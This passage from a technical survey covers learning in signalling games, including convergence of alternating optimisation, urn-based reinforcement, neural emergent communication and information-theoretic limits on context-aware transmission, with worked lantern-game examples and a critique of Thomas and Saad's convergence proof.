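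### Constraints that join the players

Players with a common objective can also get stuck if a constraint links their choices. Suppose a speaker puts effort x into being precise and a listener puts effort y into checking the context. Both want to minimise x² + y², and the listener understands only if x + y ≥ 1.

Suppose the speaker and listener start at (1, 0), with the speaker doing all the work. The speaker cannot do less without breaking the constraint, and the cost would rise if the listener alone did more. They therefore stay there at a cost of 1, although (½, ½) would cost only ½. Every point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Hong and colleagues give a similar example, with x + y = 2 and a start at (0, 2), to show that their convergence theorem doesn't cover constraints of this kind.

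A constraint that applies to only one player, such as the sexton's surprisal limit, can cause worse problems, because the other player may leave the constrained player with no permitted strategy. *The Gauss-Seidel Method for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (Nie, Tang and Xu, 2020) gives an example in which this happens after a single move.

In the lantern game, whether alternation converges can depend on where the players start. Suppose the sexton sends as little information as he can while keeping the riders' average surprisal at or below 0.9 bits, and the riders update by Bayes' rule. If the riders start out 90% confident in what the lanterns indicate, he shows the correct number 76% of the time, the lowest rate the limit allows. They lower their confidence to 76%, he moves to 70%, and both soon settle at about 68%. But if the riders start out only 52% confident, their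 average surprisal is at least 0.94 bits whatever he does, so no strategy meets the limit.

Nie and colleagues describe two other ways alternation can fail. In one game, the players cycle forever through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), despite a small penalty for moving. In another, they converge to (1, 0), which isn't an equilibrium. The first player wants x to be as small as possible, but x must be at least 1 + y whenever y is positive. As y shrinks towards 0, x approaches 1. At y = 0 the restriction disappears, so the first player could do better by choosing x = 0.

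### Thomas and Saad's convergence claim

Thomas and Saad state in Proposition 2 that their updates converge to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof begins with the speaker's problem, which is concave when the listener's strategy is fixed, so any local optimum for the speaker is global.

However, the formula they derive may miss that optimum because it treats the signal frequencies p(u) as fixed, although they depend on the speaker's strategy. Including this dependence adds a term to the derivative that depends on the average semantic information of the states in which the speaker sends u. If every state is equally informative, the term is the same for every signal and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

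A strategy that the formula leaves unchanged is not necessarily a best reply. Suppose land and sea are equally likely, the semantic information is 1 for land and 4 for sea, and the sexton shows the correct number of lanterns nine times in ten. The average semantic information is then 1.3 when he shows one lantern and 3.7 when he shows two.

The listener's problem isn't concave, because its objective includes terms of the form l log l, which curve upwards. Thomas and Saad replace these terms with their tangent at the listener's current strategy. The tangent to an upward-curving function lies below it everywhere else, so the new objective is a lower bound that touches the true one at the current strategy. Maximising this bound therefore cannot lower the true objective.

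A bound that replaces the objective should lie above a cost that the players minimise or below a payoff that they maximise, as Thomas and Saad's does. Hong and colleagues give an example where the bound is on the wrong side. Two players minimise (x + y)², with x and y between −1 and 1, and the cost has a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). If the players minimise the tangent instead, each jumps to −1 or 1 and they never reach (0, 0), because the tangent lies below the cost.

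They then conclude that maximising the bound gives a local optimum of the original objective, because the bound is concave. This doesn't follow. Suppose the task is to maximise x² between −1 and 1, starting from x = 0. The tangent there is a flat lower bound, so x = 0 is one of the tangent's maxima, although it is the minimum of x².

The lantern game has the same problem at the uniform start. Suppose land and sea are equally likely, carry 1 bit of semantic information each and lead to different conclusions. Lanterns are free, and the surprisal limit is at least 1 bit. If both players start with uniform strategies, the updates don't change them. The sexton sends no information and is within the limit, so he cannot do better. The riders' objective is 0, but they can raise it to about 0.015 bits by reading one lantern as land 60% of the time and two as sea 60% of the time. Any smaller shift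 in the same direction also raises it, so the algorithm has stopped at a protocol that isn't a local Nash equilibrium.

The tangent argument doesn't fully justify the listener's formula either, because the formula also relies on the assumption that each state is likely after only one signal. With 20 equally frequent signals and a uniform listener, this assumption makes the overall probability of a reading 20 times too small. The formula then doesn't exactly maximise the bound, so the argument no longer guarantees that the listener's objective won't fall.

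For the convergence of the alternating updates themselves, Thomas and Saad say only that the proof is classical, and cite Hong and colleagues. The assumptions of that proof don't match their game:

| The cited proof assumes | Thomas and Saad's game |
|---|---|
| Both players improve the same objective | The speaker minimises the information sent, while the listener maximises the information extracted |
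| Each player's permitted strategies stay the same | The speaker's depend on the listener's surprisal |
| The objective stays the same from round to round | The algorithm adjusts λ in every round |
| An approximate step optimises a suitable bound exactly | The listener's formula approximates the bound again |

The argument does support a weaker claim about fixed points. Suppose the states are equally informative, the speaker can meet the surprisal limit, and the listener maximises the bound exactly. Then, at a fixed point, the speaker plays a best reply and the listener cannot improve to first order. The fixed point is a local equilibrium if no small change would raise the listener's true objective, but this condition must be checked separately. A perfect code meets it, while the uniform lantern protocol does not.

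The proof doesn't show that the updates must reach a fixed point. The updates appeared to settle in Thomas and Saad's simulations, and the lantern example with a limit of 0.9 bits shows that a constrained game can converge from a good start. An engineer who uses the algorithm should still test the final protocol against each player's best reply and repeat the run from several slightly random starts.

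### Repairing the argument

The simplest fix is to give both players the same objective, as Zaslavsky and colleagues do, and keep λ fixed during each run. An engineer who needs to meet a surprisal limit can run the procedure for several values of λ and keep the protocol that meets the limit with the least information. This takes more runs than adjusting λ within a single run, but the shared objective cannot get worse during any of them.

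Replacing a constraint with a penalty has a similar effect. In the effort example, suppose the players drop the rule that x + y ≥ 1 and instead add 10(1 − x − y)² to the cost whenever they fall short. From (1, 0), the speaker can now reduce x to 0.91, and the listener responds by raising y to 0.08. They gradually approach (0.476, 0.476), which is close to the best solution but slightly short of the original requirement. A larger penalty would reduce the shortfall but slow their progress.

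Facchinei and colleagues' generalised potential games offer a way to keep the constraint. In these games, every player faces the same joint constraint, and a single potential function improves whenever any player does. If the players start within the constraint, each always has a permitted strategy, because they can keep their current one.

The algorithm adds a penalty to each player's cost, equal to τ times the squared distance between the player's new strategy and the current one. If each player's problem is convex, τ can stay constant. If not, the algorithm reduces it towards zero by a set rule. With two players, the method converges even without the penalty. The permitted sets must also change without sudden jumps, which excludes the example in which a restriction disappeared at y = 0. Under these conditions, every limit point is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

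To use this result, Thomas and Saad would have to apply the surprisal limit to the listener as well, and find a potential. The loop test shows that their objectives have no exact potential even if λ is fixed. In the lantern game with 1 bit of semantic information in each state, if the sexton and the riders each switch between being right 50% and 75% of the time, the gains around the loop cancel only when λ is about 0.43. If the riders' higher level is 90% instead, the gains cancel only when λ is about 0.31, so no single λ works for both cases.

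A looser potential might still exist, since Facchinei and colleagues don't require a potential to match each player's gains exactly. Nie and colleagues give a numerical test for generalised potential games, but it is designed for polynomial objectives and constraints, and Thomas and Saad's contain logarithms.

Some design choices are discrete, such as which signal to assign to a state. In *Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems*, Fabiani, Franci and colleagues extend the idea of penalising movement to potential games that mix discrete and continuous choices. Their methods converge to an exact or an approximate equilibrium.

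None of these results for potential games guarantees the best equilibrium. Facchinei and colleagues note that the equilibria their algorithms reach don't necessarily minimise the potential. In the effort example, adding a penalty for moving gives a player even less reason to leave (1, 0), so the speaker would go on making all the effort.

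## Learning the protocol from reward alone

A player has to know the other's strategy to compute a best reply, and the listener also needs to know the state probabilities. Many learners know neither. The speaker sees the state, the listener sees the signal, and afterwards both find out only whether the round succeeded.

### Learning with urns

The simplest learning rule for such players is Roth–Erev reinforcement, which takes its name from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. A player chooses each option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. In the lantern game, we can picture the rule with urns:

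1. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each holding a ball marked "one" and a ball marked "two". The riders have an urn for each signal, each holding a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea".
2. The sexton draws a ball from the urn for the current state and shows that number of lanterns.
3. The riders draw a ball from the urn for that signal and defend the place it indicates.
4. Both players put their balls back. If the riders were right, each player also adds another ball of the kind just drawn.

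Suppose the first round succeeds with one lantern for land. The next time the troops come by land, the chance of success is 61% instead of 50%. If they come by sea, it falls to 42%, because the riders are now more likely to read one lantern as land. The average rises only slightly, to 51.4%.

Both players add balls in the same rounds, so their urns always contain matching numbers. Let a and b be the numbers of "one" and "two" balls in the sexton's land urn, and c and d the numbers in his sea urn. A formula in Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, then amounts to

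chance of success = ½ + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The chance is at least ½, and it equals ½ only when ad = bc. In that case the sexton shows one lantern equally often in both states, which game theorists call babbling.

Argiento and colleagues prove that the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability ½. Babbling protocols are rest points, but learning tends to carry the players away from them once chance has shifted the contents of the urns toward either code. The hardest part of the proof is ruling out outcomes in which one state's or signal's share of the balls tends to 0, because chance has too little effect near those outcomes for the usual argument to work.

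The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes. Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*. After a million rounds, three runs still had a success rate below 80%, though all three eventually approached a perfect code.

Context can make a code easier to learn as well as shorter. In the earlier game with four states and two kinds of weather, suppose both players keep separate urns for each kind of weather, and the riders consider only the two states possible in the current weather. The game then splits into two lantern games, so the theorem guarantees that the players will learn a perfect ambiguous code. If the riders don't know the weather, the players need four signals for four states, and the theorem no longer applies.

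### What goes wrong with more states

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extended the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. The chance of success still rises on average and converges, but not always to 1.

The learned protocol can be drawn as a graph, with a line between a state and a signal if the players keep using them together. The lines divide the states and signals into separate groups. In the limit, each group consists of either one signal and the states it covers, or one state and its signals. Hu and colleagues prove that every arrangement of this kind has a positive probability, provided it includes every state and signal. Partial pooling with three states is one such arrangement, so the proof settles a question that Argiento and colleagues had left open.

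The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. If one signal covers several states, the listener's probabilities of naming each of them add up to 1, so the group adds as much to the success rate as one perfectly signalled state. Partial pooling with three states has two groups, which gives the 2/3 found earlier.

Barrett measured how often runs fall short, using 1,000 runs of a million rounds for each size of game.

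| Equally likely states, with as many signals | Runs without a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Barrett says that a run fails if its success rate is below 80%, but the failure rate he reports for eight states matches the share of runs below 87.5% in his breakdown. Most of those failures were mild, since 54.8% of all eight-state runs had a success rate between 75% and 87.5%, as one would expect if the players were approaching seven groups instead of eight.

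Barrett conjectured that no run would settle at a success rate below one half if there were at least as many signals as states. The theorem of Hu and colleagues contradicts this. With five states and five signals, the sender can use one signal for four of the states and the other four signals for the fifth, which makes two groups and a success rate of 2/5. Such outcomes must be rare, since Barrett never saw one, even in his runs with eight states.

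Longer training hardly helps once a run has settled. With four states, the failure rate was 32% after 10,000 rounds and 22% after a million. In a smaller batch of 100 runs, it was still 19% after 100 million rounds.

Players learn a perfect code much less often when some states are more likely than others. In batches of 100 three-state runs, 92 reached a perfect code when the states were equally likely. The number fell to 69 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, to 12 with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and to none with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Rare states bring few rewards, so players can do well without learning separate signals for them.

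Spare signals make learning fail less often, but the players end up with synonyms. Adding a fourth signal to the three-state game reduced failures from 12% to 1.5% in batches of 200 runs, and with a fifth there were none.

### When evolution leads to pooling

Populations can fall into the same traps. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, strategies that earn more than average spread:

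rate of change of x_i = x_i × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff)

Here x_i is the share of the population using strategy i. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues explain in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that common interest guarantees such a population will converge. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to a signalling system.

When the states are not equally likely, a region of starting mixtures leads to listeners who ignore the signal. Suppose the troops come by land four times in five. Riders who read two lanterns as sea do better than riders who always defend the road only if two lanterns appear more than four times as often when the troops come by sea as when they come by land. If the sextons use a mixture of strategies, this condition may not hold. Riders who read the lanterns then become rarer, and sextons who use the lanterns carefully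 lose their advantage too.

With three or more states, some starting mixtures lead to partial pooling even if the states are equally likely. Huttegger (2007) showed in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that partial communication can evolve with positive probability, and Pawlowitsch (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* by analysing neutral stability. Jäger found that signal costs and unequally likely states can also lead many populations to poor equilibria.

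A population can drift between different partially pooling mixtures without lowering its payoff, so a small amount of mutation can change the outcome. Huttegger and colleagues report that in the three-state game with mutation, there is at least one rest point near each family of partial pooling equilibria, and that it is unstable at every mutation rate.

When two states are not equally likely, nearly all starting mixtures lead to signalling if the listeners mutate at least as often as the speakers. If the listeners mutate much less often, a population that ignores the signal can be stable. This is a reason to keep the listener experimenting as well as the speaker.

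### Training neural speakers and listeners

Urns are impractical when the states are images or positions, because a player rarely meets exactly the same state twice. A neural network can apply what it learned from one state to similar ones. The speaker's network takes in the state and outputs the probabilities s(u|z), and the listener's takes in the signal and outputs l(z|u).

A policy gradient method trains them from reward alone. If θ stands for the speaker's parameters, then

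slope of average reward = average of (r − b) × slope of log s(u|z)

Both slopes are with respect to θ, r is the reward in a round, and b is a baseline such as the recent average reward. The speaker adjusts its parameters to make the signal it sent more likely in that state when r is above b, and less likely when r is below b. The listener adjusts its interpretations in the same way, and neither needs access to the other's network.

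Rewards give a noisy estimate of the slope, because the speaker doesn't learn what would have happened with another signal. A Gumbel-softmax relaxation avoids some of this noise by temporarily replacing the single signal with a blend. It adds a random number g_u to the logarithm of each signal's probability and gives the signal the weight

exp[(log s(u|z) + g_u)/τ] / Σ_v exp[(log s(v|z) + g_v)/τ]

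The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each signal has the largest weight with exactly its original probability. The temperature τ controls how much the signals are blended. Suppose the sexton would show one lantern with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.43 for one lantern and 0.57 for two. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.05 and 0.95, which is close to an ordinary signal.

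Because the weights vary smoothly, training can trace the listener's error back through the signal to the speaker's parameters. This requires more than a reward, since the designer has to connect the two networks during training. A high temperature also lets the players rely on blends of signals that they cannot send after training. In 2017, Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov found that a version of the relaxation learned an image-guessing game much faster than a policy gradient did and produced more effective protocols.

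### Moving at the same time

In alternating optimisation, each player responds to the other's latest strategy. Neural players usually update at the same time, so each responds to a strategy that the other is about to change.

If both players switch to exact best replies at the same time, they can fail to ever agree. Suppose the sexton uses the historical lantern code and the riders read it the wrong way round. If only one player changes, they communicate perfectly. If both change, the sexton adopts the swapped code just as the riders adopt the historical one, so they are still mismatched, and the same thing happens in every later round.

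Small gradient steps are safer when the players share a payoff, because the payoff rises if the steps are small enough and the slopes are accurate. But it may rise very slowly. Let p be the probability that the sexton follows the historical code and q the probability that the riders read it that way. The average payoff is

½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

Neither player can gain by changing alone when p and q are both ½. Near that point, a change by one player barely affects the payoff. If q is 0.51, raising p by 0.1 adds only 0.002. The players would need to average about 62,500 rounds to reduce the random error in their payoff estimate to that size. If they start badly mismatched, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, equal small steps first move both values towards ½, the babbling equilibrium.

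Signal costs can turn babbling into silence. Suppose the second lantern costs 0.1. When the troops come by sea, showing it raises the chance of success by 2q − 1, so showing it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.55. For untrained riders, q is lower than this. A sexton who learns faster than the riders do will stop using the second lantern, and the riders will then have no chance to learn what it means.

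### Getting out of poor equilibria

The simplest remedy is to train several pairs from different random starts and keep the best. Barrett's failure rates imply that, for at least a 99% chance of getting at least one perfect code, two runs are enough with three states, four runs with four states, and nine runs with eight states. Restarts are less useful when the states have very unequal probabilities, since none of his 100 runs with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 succeeded.

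Penalties help the players unlearn unsuccessful behaviour. Barrett let players remove balls after a failure, as long as at least one of each kind remained. The table shows the share of runs in which the success rate was above 80% with four states, or at least 87.5% with eight.

| Balls added after success, removed after failure | 4 states | 8 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 3, 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
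| 2, 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1, 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |

The penalty that worked best with four states was harmful with eight. With eight states, untrained players fail seven times in eight, so that penalty removes most of what they gain. A designer therefore has to tune the penalty to the game.

Exploration noise helps the players learn the protocol if it affects what they remember. When Barrett multiplied the weight of every ball by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each round, every run with three, four or eight states approached a perfect success rate. Adding noise only to the speaker's signals didn't help.

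In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) found that forgetting old rewards has a similar benefit. They used three states with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a learning rule based on human behaviour. When the players forgot 0.1% of their accumulated weights in each round, 36% of runs ended with a success rate below 93%. When they forgot 1%, no runs did, and the average success rate was 98.6%. Forgetting 30% lowered the average to 93.7%, because the players were also forgetting the good code.

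In an extreme version, players remember only the last outcome. They keep their response to a state or signal if it succeeds and pick a new one at random if it fails. Barrett and Zollman prove that this rule reaches a signalling system with any number of states, whatever their probabilities, if there are equally many signals. If two states share a signal, another signal is unused, and the listener must be wrong in at least one of the two states. After such a failure, the speaker may happen to try the unused signal. Once every state has its own signal, the listener can correct its interpretations one at a time. This sequence always has a positive probability, so it happens eventually, and the players then stop changing their responses because they no longer fail. But a single transmission error can break the code, so the rule works poorly on a noisy channel.

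A different arrangement of the urns removes the poor equilibria without penalties or forgetting. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer gave the speaker an urn for each signal, filled with balls representing states. The speaker draws from the first signal's urn and sends that signal if the ball matches the current state. Otherwise it tries the next urn, and it stays silent if none matches. The listener goes through its acts in the same way. If the urn for the one-lantern signal contains nine "land" balls and one "sea" ball, a sexton who sees an attack by sea will pass over that signal nine times in ten. A signal that already belongs to one state is therefore unlikely to spread to another.

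Shearer proved in 2025 that this rule reaches a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of states and any state probabilities, again with as many signals as states. In simulations with five states, one of which occurred only 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9% after ten million rounds. But the rule starts slowly. In the lantern game, its initial success rate is only 28% because the players often do nothing.

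Unequal initial strategies break the symmetry between signals. In the two-state urn game, Argiento and colleagues show that changing the initial strategies changes the probability of each code but not whether the players eventually succeed. A designer can therefore make several pairs more likely to learn compatible codes by giving them the same initial bias. Barrett and Zollman report that poor equilibria are less likely when the initial weights are much smaller than each reward, apparently because the players explore more quickly at first.

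Another remedy is to give the players a bonus for communicating, even before communication raises their reward in the game. The speaker's bonus can be the mutual information I(Z;U), and the listener's can be the difference that the signal makes to its choice of act. Near the babbling point, each player would otherwise have almost no reason to change until the other does, but the bonuses let the speaker develop distinct signals even while the listener ignores them. Tom Eccles and colleagues tested bonuses of this kind in 2019 and found that they improved learning in both a one-step game and a longer one. However, an information bonus can encourage the speaker to report irrelevant details, so it makes sense to phase it out once the code works.

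The understanding weight λ can also change during training. In the soft version of the lantern game, players with λ = 2 developed a code from a slight bias, while players with λ = 0.5 lost that bias. Starting with a large λ and lowering it later lets a code form before the pressure to save information becomes strong.

Continuous states give a reason to do the opposite. In the rectangle with sides of 0.9 and 1, two signals could split either side in half, and splitting the longer one was better. Suppose the speaker sends each signal with a probability proportional to exp(−β‖z − ẑ_u‖²), so that β has the same role as λ. When β is small, both prototypes settle at the centre. A small separation between them along one side grows only if 2β times the variance along that side exceeds 1, which requires β to be above 6 for the long side and above about 7.4 for the short side. If the prototypes have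 a little noise, raising β slowly, which engineers call deterministic annealing, makes them separate along the long side first and find the better split.

### Recent learned protocols

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents to both move and communicate. Two agents search a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the three-by-three area around it. The grid holds two items with different scores, but each agent can see only one of the scores. To succeed, both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time, within ten steps. They cannot see each other, but at each step they can send one of four symbols. The reward is 1 plus a bonus for speed if they succeed, and −1 if they fail.

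Each agent learned separately with proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the agent's behaviour. The agents shared no parameters and treated their partners as part of the environment. They succeeded more than 95% of the time, both in this game and in one where they had to collect items in the order the items appeared.

Yet an agent that worked well with its partner failed when the researchers paired it with a copy of itself. Each agent had learned to read its partner's code but not its own, and the reward did not require the two codes to match. If each agent randomly assigned the same four symbols one-to-one to the same four meanings, their codes would match only one time in 24.

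Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues proposed two remedies: training each agent with several partners and having it sometimes play with itself. With self-play, the agents developed codes they could use in both directions. In larger populations where each agent met only its neighbours, agents that were closer together developed more similar languages.

Shearer tried building this property into the learner. In one of his models, an agent uses the same set of urns to speak and to interpret what it hears, combining the urns with what it expects in the current context. In simulations, two such agents converged on the same code without feedback on whether their guesses were right.

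Other researchers have studied signals with several parts. Suppose one sexton reports the route and another reports the numbers, each with one or two lanterns. Barrett found that learners can develop this two-part code almost as reliably as one with four separate signals, with a failure rate of 26.9% compared with 21.9% for the four-signal code. But the standard listener has a separate urn for each pair of signals, so it never learns what either part means by itself. If the second signal is lost, the riders cannot work out the route from the first.

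Freeborn changed what the listener learns from and left the rest of the standard game largely the same. His "minimalist" listener reinforces its response to each part separately, while his "generalist" learns from all the available information, including the combinations of parts. Genuine understanding of the parts can evolve with either listener.

Language models can develop shared codes without retraining, by using the text of their earlier rounds. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents chose a name from a shared list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on shared names. This game has no hidden state to report, so it is more like Lewis's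 example of the telephone callers than his signalling games. Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a game closer to Lewis's signalling games in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), in which one player describes an item in an artificial language for the other to identify. Pairs of language models developed vocabularies that worked reliably, as did pairs of one person and one model.

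## Cutting transmission to what the listener needs

A protocol can succeed every time and still send more than the listener needs. To see how much an engineer could cut, we need to know the fewest bits with which it could still succeed every time. That number depends on what the listener already knows, what the listener will do with the answer, and whether the speaker knows these things.

### The floor

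Suppose the listener already knows Y, which could be the context, an earlier message or a sensor reading. The listener needs only the relevant meaning φ(z), the part of the state on which the task depends. If the listener is to get φ(z) right every time, the speaker must send on average at least

H(φ(z)|Y) bits

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, use a chain of inequalities that leads to this floor:

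H(U) ≥ H(U|Y) ≥ H(φ(z)|Y)

The first step holds because knowing Y cannot raise the average uncertainty about the signal. The second holds because the listener works out φ(z) from the signal and Y, so given Y, φ(z) cannot be more uncertain than the signal. The average length of a binary code for the signals is at least H(U), so it is also at least the floor.

A single round may not reach the floor, because a codeword has a whole number of bits. If the troops come by land three times in four, the entropy is 0.81 bits, but each report still takes one bit. A sexton who reports two invasions at a time can send one bit for "land both times", two bits for "land, then sea", and three bits for each of the other two cases, an average of 0.84 bits per invasion.

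Thomas and Saad illustrate the saving with objects that each have one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles. A speaker who describes all three attributes must distinguish 64 cases, which takes 6 bits. If style is irrelevant to the listener's task, 16 cases remain, which take 4 bits. If the listener would draw only four different conclusions from those 16, 2 bits are enough.

The minimum is two bits only when the four conclusions are equally likely. Suppose the 16 cases are equally likely, but 13 lead to the same conclusion and each of the other three conclusions follows from one case. The entropy of the conclusion is then about 0.99 bits, roughly half the figure in the example.

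The size of a saving therefore depends heavily on the task. In another simulation, Thomas and Saad report that their system sent 1,000 times fewer bits than a conventional one. Their listener had to answer a yes-or-no question about measurements from five devices, which takes at most one bit, while the conventional system tried to reproduce the measurements. A more demanding question would have given a smaller saving.

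### When only the listener knows the context

The lower bound is the same whether or not the speaker knows Y, but the speaker may need to know Y to reach it. The game with three objects, in which the listener sees two of them and has to pick one, is a good test. If the objects are states 1, 2 and 3, the possible contexts are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, all equally likely. Each context leaves two equally likely states, so H(Z|C) is 1 bit.

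If both players see the context, two signals are enough. If the speaker sees only the state, the players need three signals to avoid errors. Witsenhausen (1976), in *The zero-error side information problem and chromatic numbers*, showed that finding the smallest number of signals is then the same as a problem about colouring a graph:

1. Draw a point for each state.
2. Join two points with a line if some context allows both states.
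3. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour, using as few colours as possible.

Each colour is a signal. Two states can share a signal only if no context allows both, because otherwise the listener sometimes couldn't tell them apart. In the three-state game the lines form a triangle, which needs three colours. The four-state lantern game has two separate lines, one for each kind of weather, so two colours are enough and the sexton doesn't need to check the weather.

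Sending many states at once doesn't help with the triangle if the players allow no errors. *Improved Source Coding Exponents via Witsenhausen's Rate* (2010) restates Witsenhausen's result for blocks of n states, using a graph in which each point is a block. A line joins two different blocks if, in every position, their states are the same or share a context. Any two states in the triangle share a context, so every block needs its own signal. There are 3ⁿ blocks, so signalling takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per state, however long the blocks are.

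Blocks do help in some other games. In one such game, five states numbered 0 to 4 form a ring, and each context allows two neighbouring states. Neighbours need different signals, which takes three signals on a ring of five, so two rounds encoded separately need nine combinations. But the speaker can report two states i and j together with one of five signals, the remainder of j − 2i after division by 5. The two contexts leave four possible pairs, and these always have different remainders, so the listener can recover both states. This lowers the rate from 1.58 to 1.16 bits per state.

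If the players will accept a very small chance of error, long blocks can bring the rate down to the floor. Doshi, Shah and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed Functional Compression through Graph Coloring*, trace this kind of coding to David Slepian and Jack Wolf, who published their theorem in 1973. For the three-state game with blocks of 100 states, it could work like this:

1. Before they start, the players assign every possible block at random to one of 2¹¹⁰ numbered bins.
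2. The speaker sends the number of the bin that contains the actual block, which takes 110 bits.
3. The listener looks in that bin for a block that fits the 100 contexts.

Each context allows two states, so 2¹⁰⁰ blocks fit the contexts. The chance that at least one wrong block is in the same bin as the right one is at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The speaker has used 110 bits for the block, or 1.1 bits per state, without seeing any of the contexts. A code with no errors would need 159 bits. Longer blocks bring the rate as close to 1 bit per state as the players like.

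| Who sees the context | Errors | Bits per state in long blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | None | 1 |
| Only the listener | None | 1.58 |
| Only the listener | Very rare | Just over 1 |
| Only the speaker | None or very rare | 1.58 |

The gap between the middle rows arises only when the speaker cannot see the context. *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel* (2024) notes that when both speaker and listener can see it, the error-free rate is also H(Z|C), because they can use a separate code for each context.

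Learned protocols usually work one round at a time, and the listener acts on each signal immediately. Two devices that learn the three-state game this way cannot use the bins, so they need a third signal if the speaker doesn't see the context. That protocol looks wasteful compared with H(Z|C), but no single-round protocol could avoid errors with fewer signals.

### Sending only what a function needs

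In the colouring argument, the listener recovers the whole state. Often the listener needs only some function f(z,c) of the state and the context. Alon Orlitsky and James Roche worked out the lowest rate for this case in 2001, again for long blocks with very rare errors and a speaker who doesn't see the context.

The lowest possible rate can be well above the floor. Suppose the sexton sees the route and the numbers, with all four combinations equally likely, and the riders want to know only one of the two. If he doesn't know which, he has to send both, so the lowest possible rate is 2 bits. The floor is only 1 bit, since the riders need one yes-or-no answer.

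Harangi, Niu and Bai (2022), in *Conditional graph entropy as an alternating minimization problem*, give the general formula. Two states now have a line between them only if some context allows both and the listener needs different answers for them in that context. For each state, the speaker picks a group J that contains it and has no lines inside it. The lowest rate is

min [H(J|C) − H(J|Z)]

where the speaker may choose between groups at random, but cannot use the context to choose.

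Suppose that in the three-state game the listener has to act only when the context is {1,3}. The only line then joins states 1 and 3, so the groups are {1,2} and {2,3}. State 2 can go in either group, and the best choice is to pick one at random. This gives H(J|C) = 0.87 and H(J|Z) = 0.33, so the rate is 0.54 bits. The floor is only 0.33 bits, because the listener needs one bit in one context out of three. The rate is higher because the speaker doesn't know when that context has come up.

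Harangi and colleagues compute such rates by alternating optimisation:

1. From the speaker's current choices, work out how often each group occurs in each context.
2. For each state, choose each permitted group with a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of its frequencies, with each context weighted by its probability given that state.
3. Repeat.

Suppose the speaker starts by putting state 2 in the group {1,2} 90% of the time. This share falls to 80%, 71% and 64% over the next three iterations and continues towards 50%. Harangi and colleagues prove that the transmission rate converges to its global minimum from any start that gives every permitted choice some probability. They also derive a bound on the remaining error, so a user can tell when to stop.

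This guarantee is much stronger than the one alternation has in a signalling game. Here the groups have fixed meanings and the quantity to minimise is convex in both sets of probabilities together, so the procedure can't get stuck on one of several competing codes. The procedure calculates what a good protocol could achieve, but it doesn't show how two players who share no code would find one.

An engineer can reduce how much the speaker sends by letting the listener ask for what it needs. The riders can send one bit to pick a question, and the sexton can reply with one bit. The total is still 2 bits, but the speaker now sends only one of them, which is useful if the speaker is a small sensor and the listener has mains power. Thomas and Saad's question-and-answer phase works similarly. The dataset of shapes in their example has 244 questions, so naming one takes at most 8 bits, and a yes-or-no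 reply takes one.

### Testing the saving from context

In Theorem 2, Thomas and Saad give a lower bound of H(Z|C) on the average number of bits transmitted, compared with H(Z) for a system that ignores the context. In their comparison, a conventional system also distinguishes states that lead to the same conclusions, so its lower bound is higher still.

The proof takes for granted that the listener can already identify the context. But in their game only the speaker sees it, and the listener has to infer it. If the listener has nothing to go on except the current signal, the signal has to identify the state by itself, and the floor goes back to

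H(Z) = H(Z|C) + I(Z;C)

The mutual information I(Z;C) equals the number of bits that context was supposed to save. In the four-state lantern game it is 1 bit, so riders who cannot see the weather need 2 bits instead of 1. In the three-state game it is 0.58 bits.

Sending a context label with every state doesn't recover the loss. The label takes at least H(C) bits on average, and the I(Z;C) bits it saves can't exceed H(C). With 35 equally likely contexts, as in Thomas and Saad's convergence test, the label takes about 5.1 bits. Each context allows at least five of the 100 states, so if the states are equally likely both overall and within each context, the label saves at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

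The label becomes worthwhile if the context lasts. Over 20 states in the same context, a 5.1-bit label adds about 0.26 bits per state, which brings the average total close to H(Z|C). The listener may not need a label, because earlier answers can identify the context just as well. Thomas and Saad's listener keeps a record of those answers, so their assumption is reasonable late in a long exchange but wrong at the beginning. Devices whose context changes with every message would save nothing.

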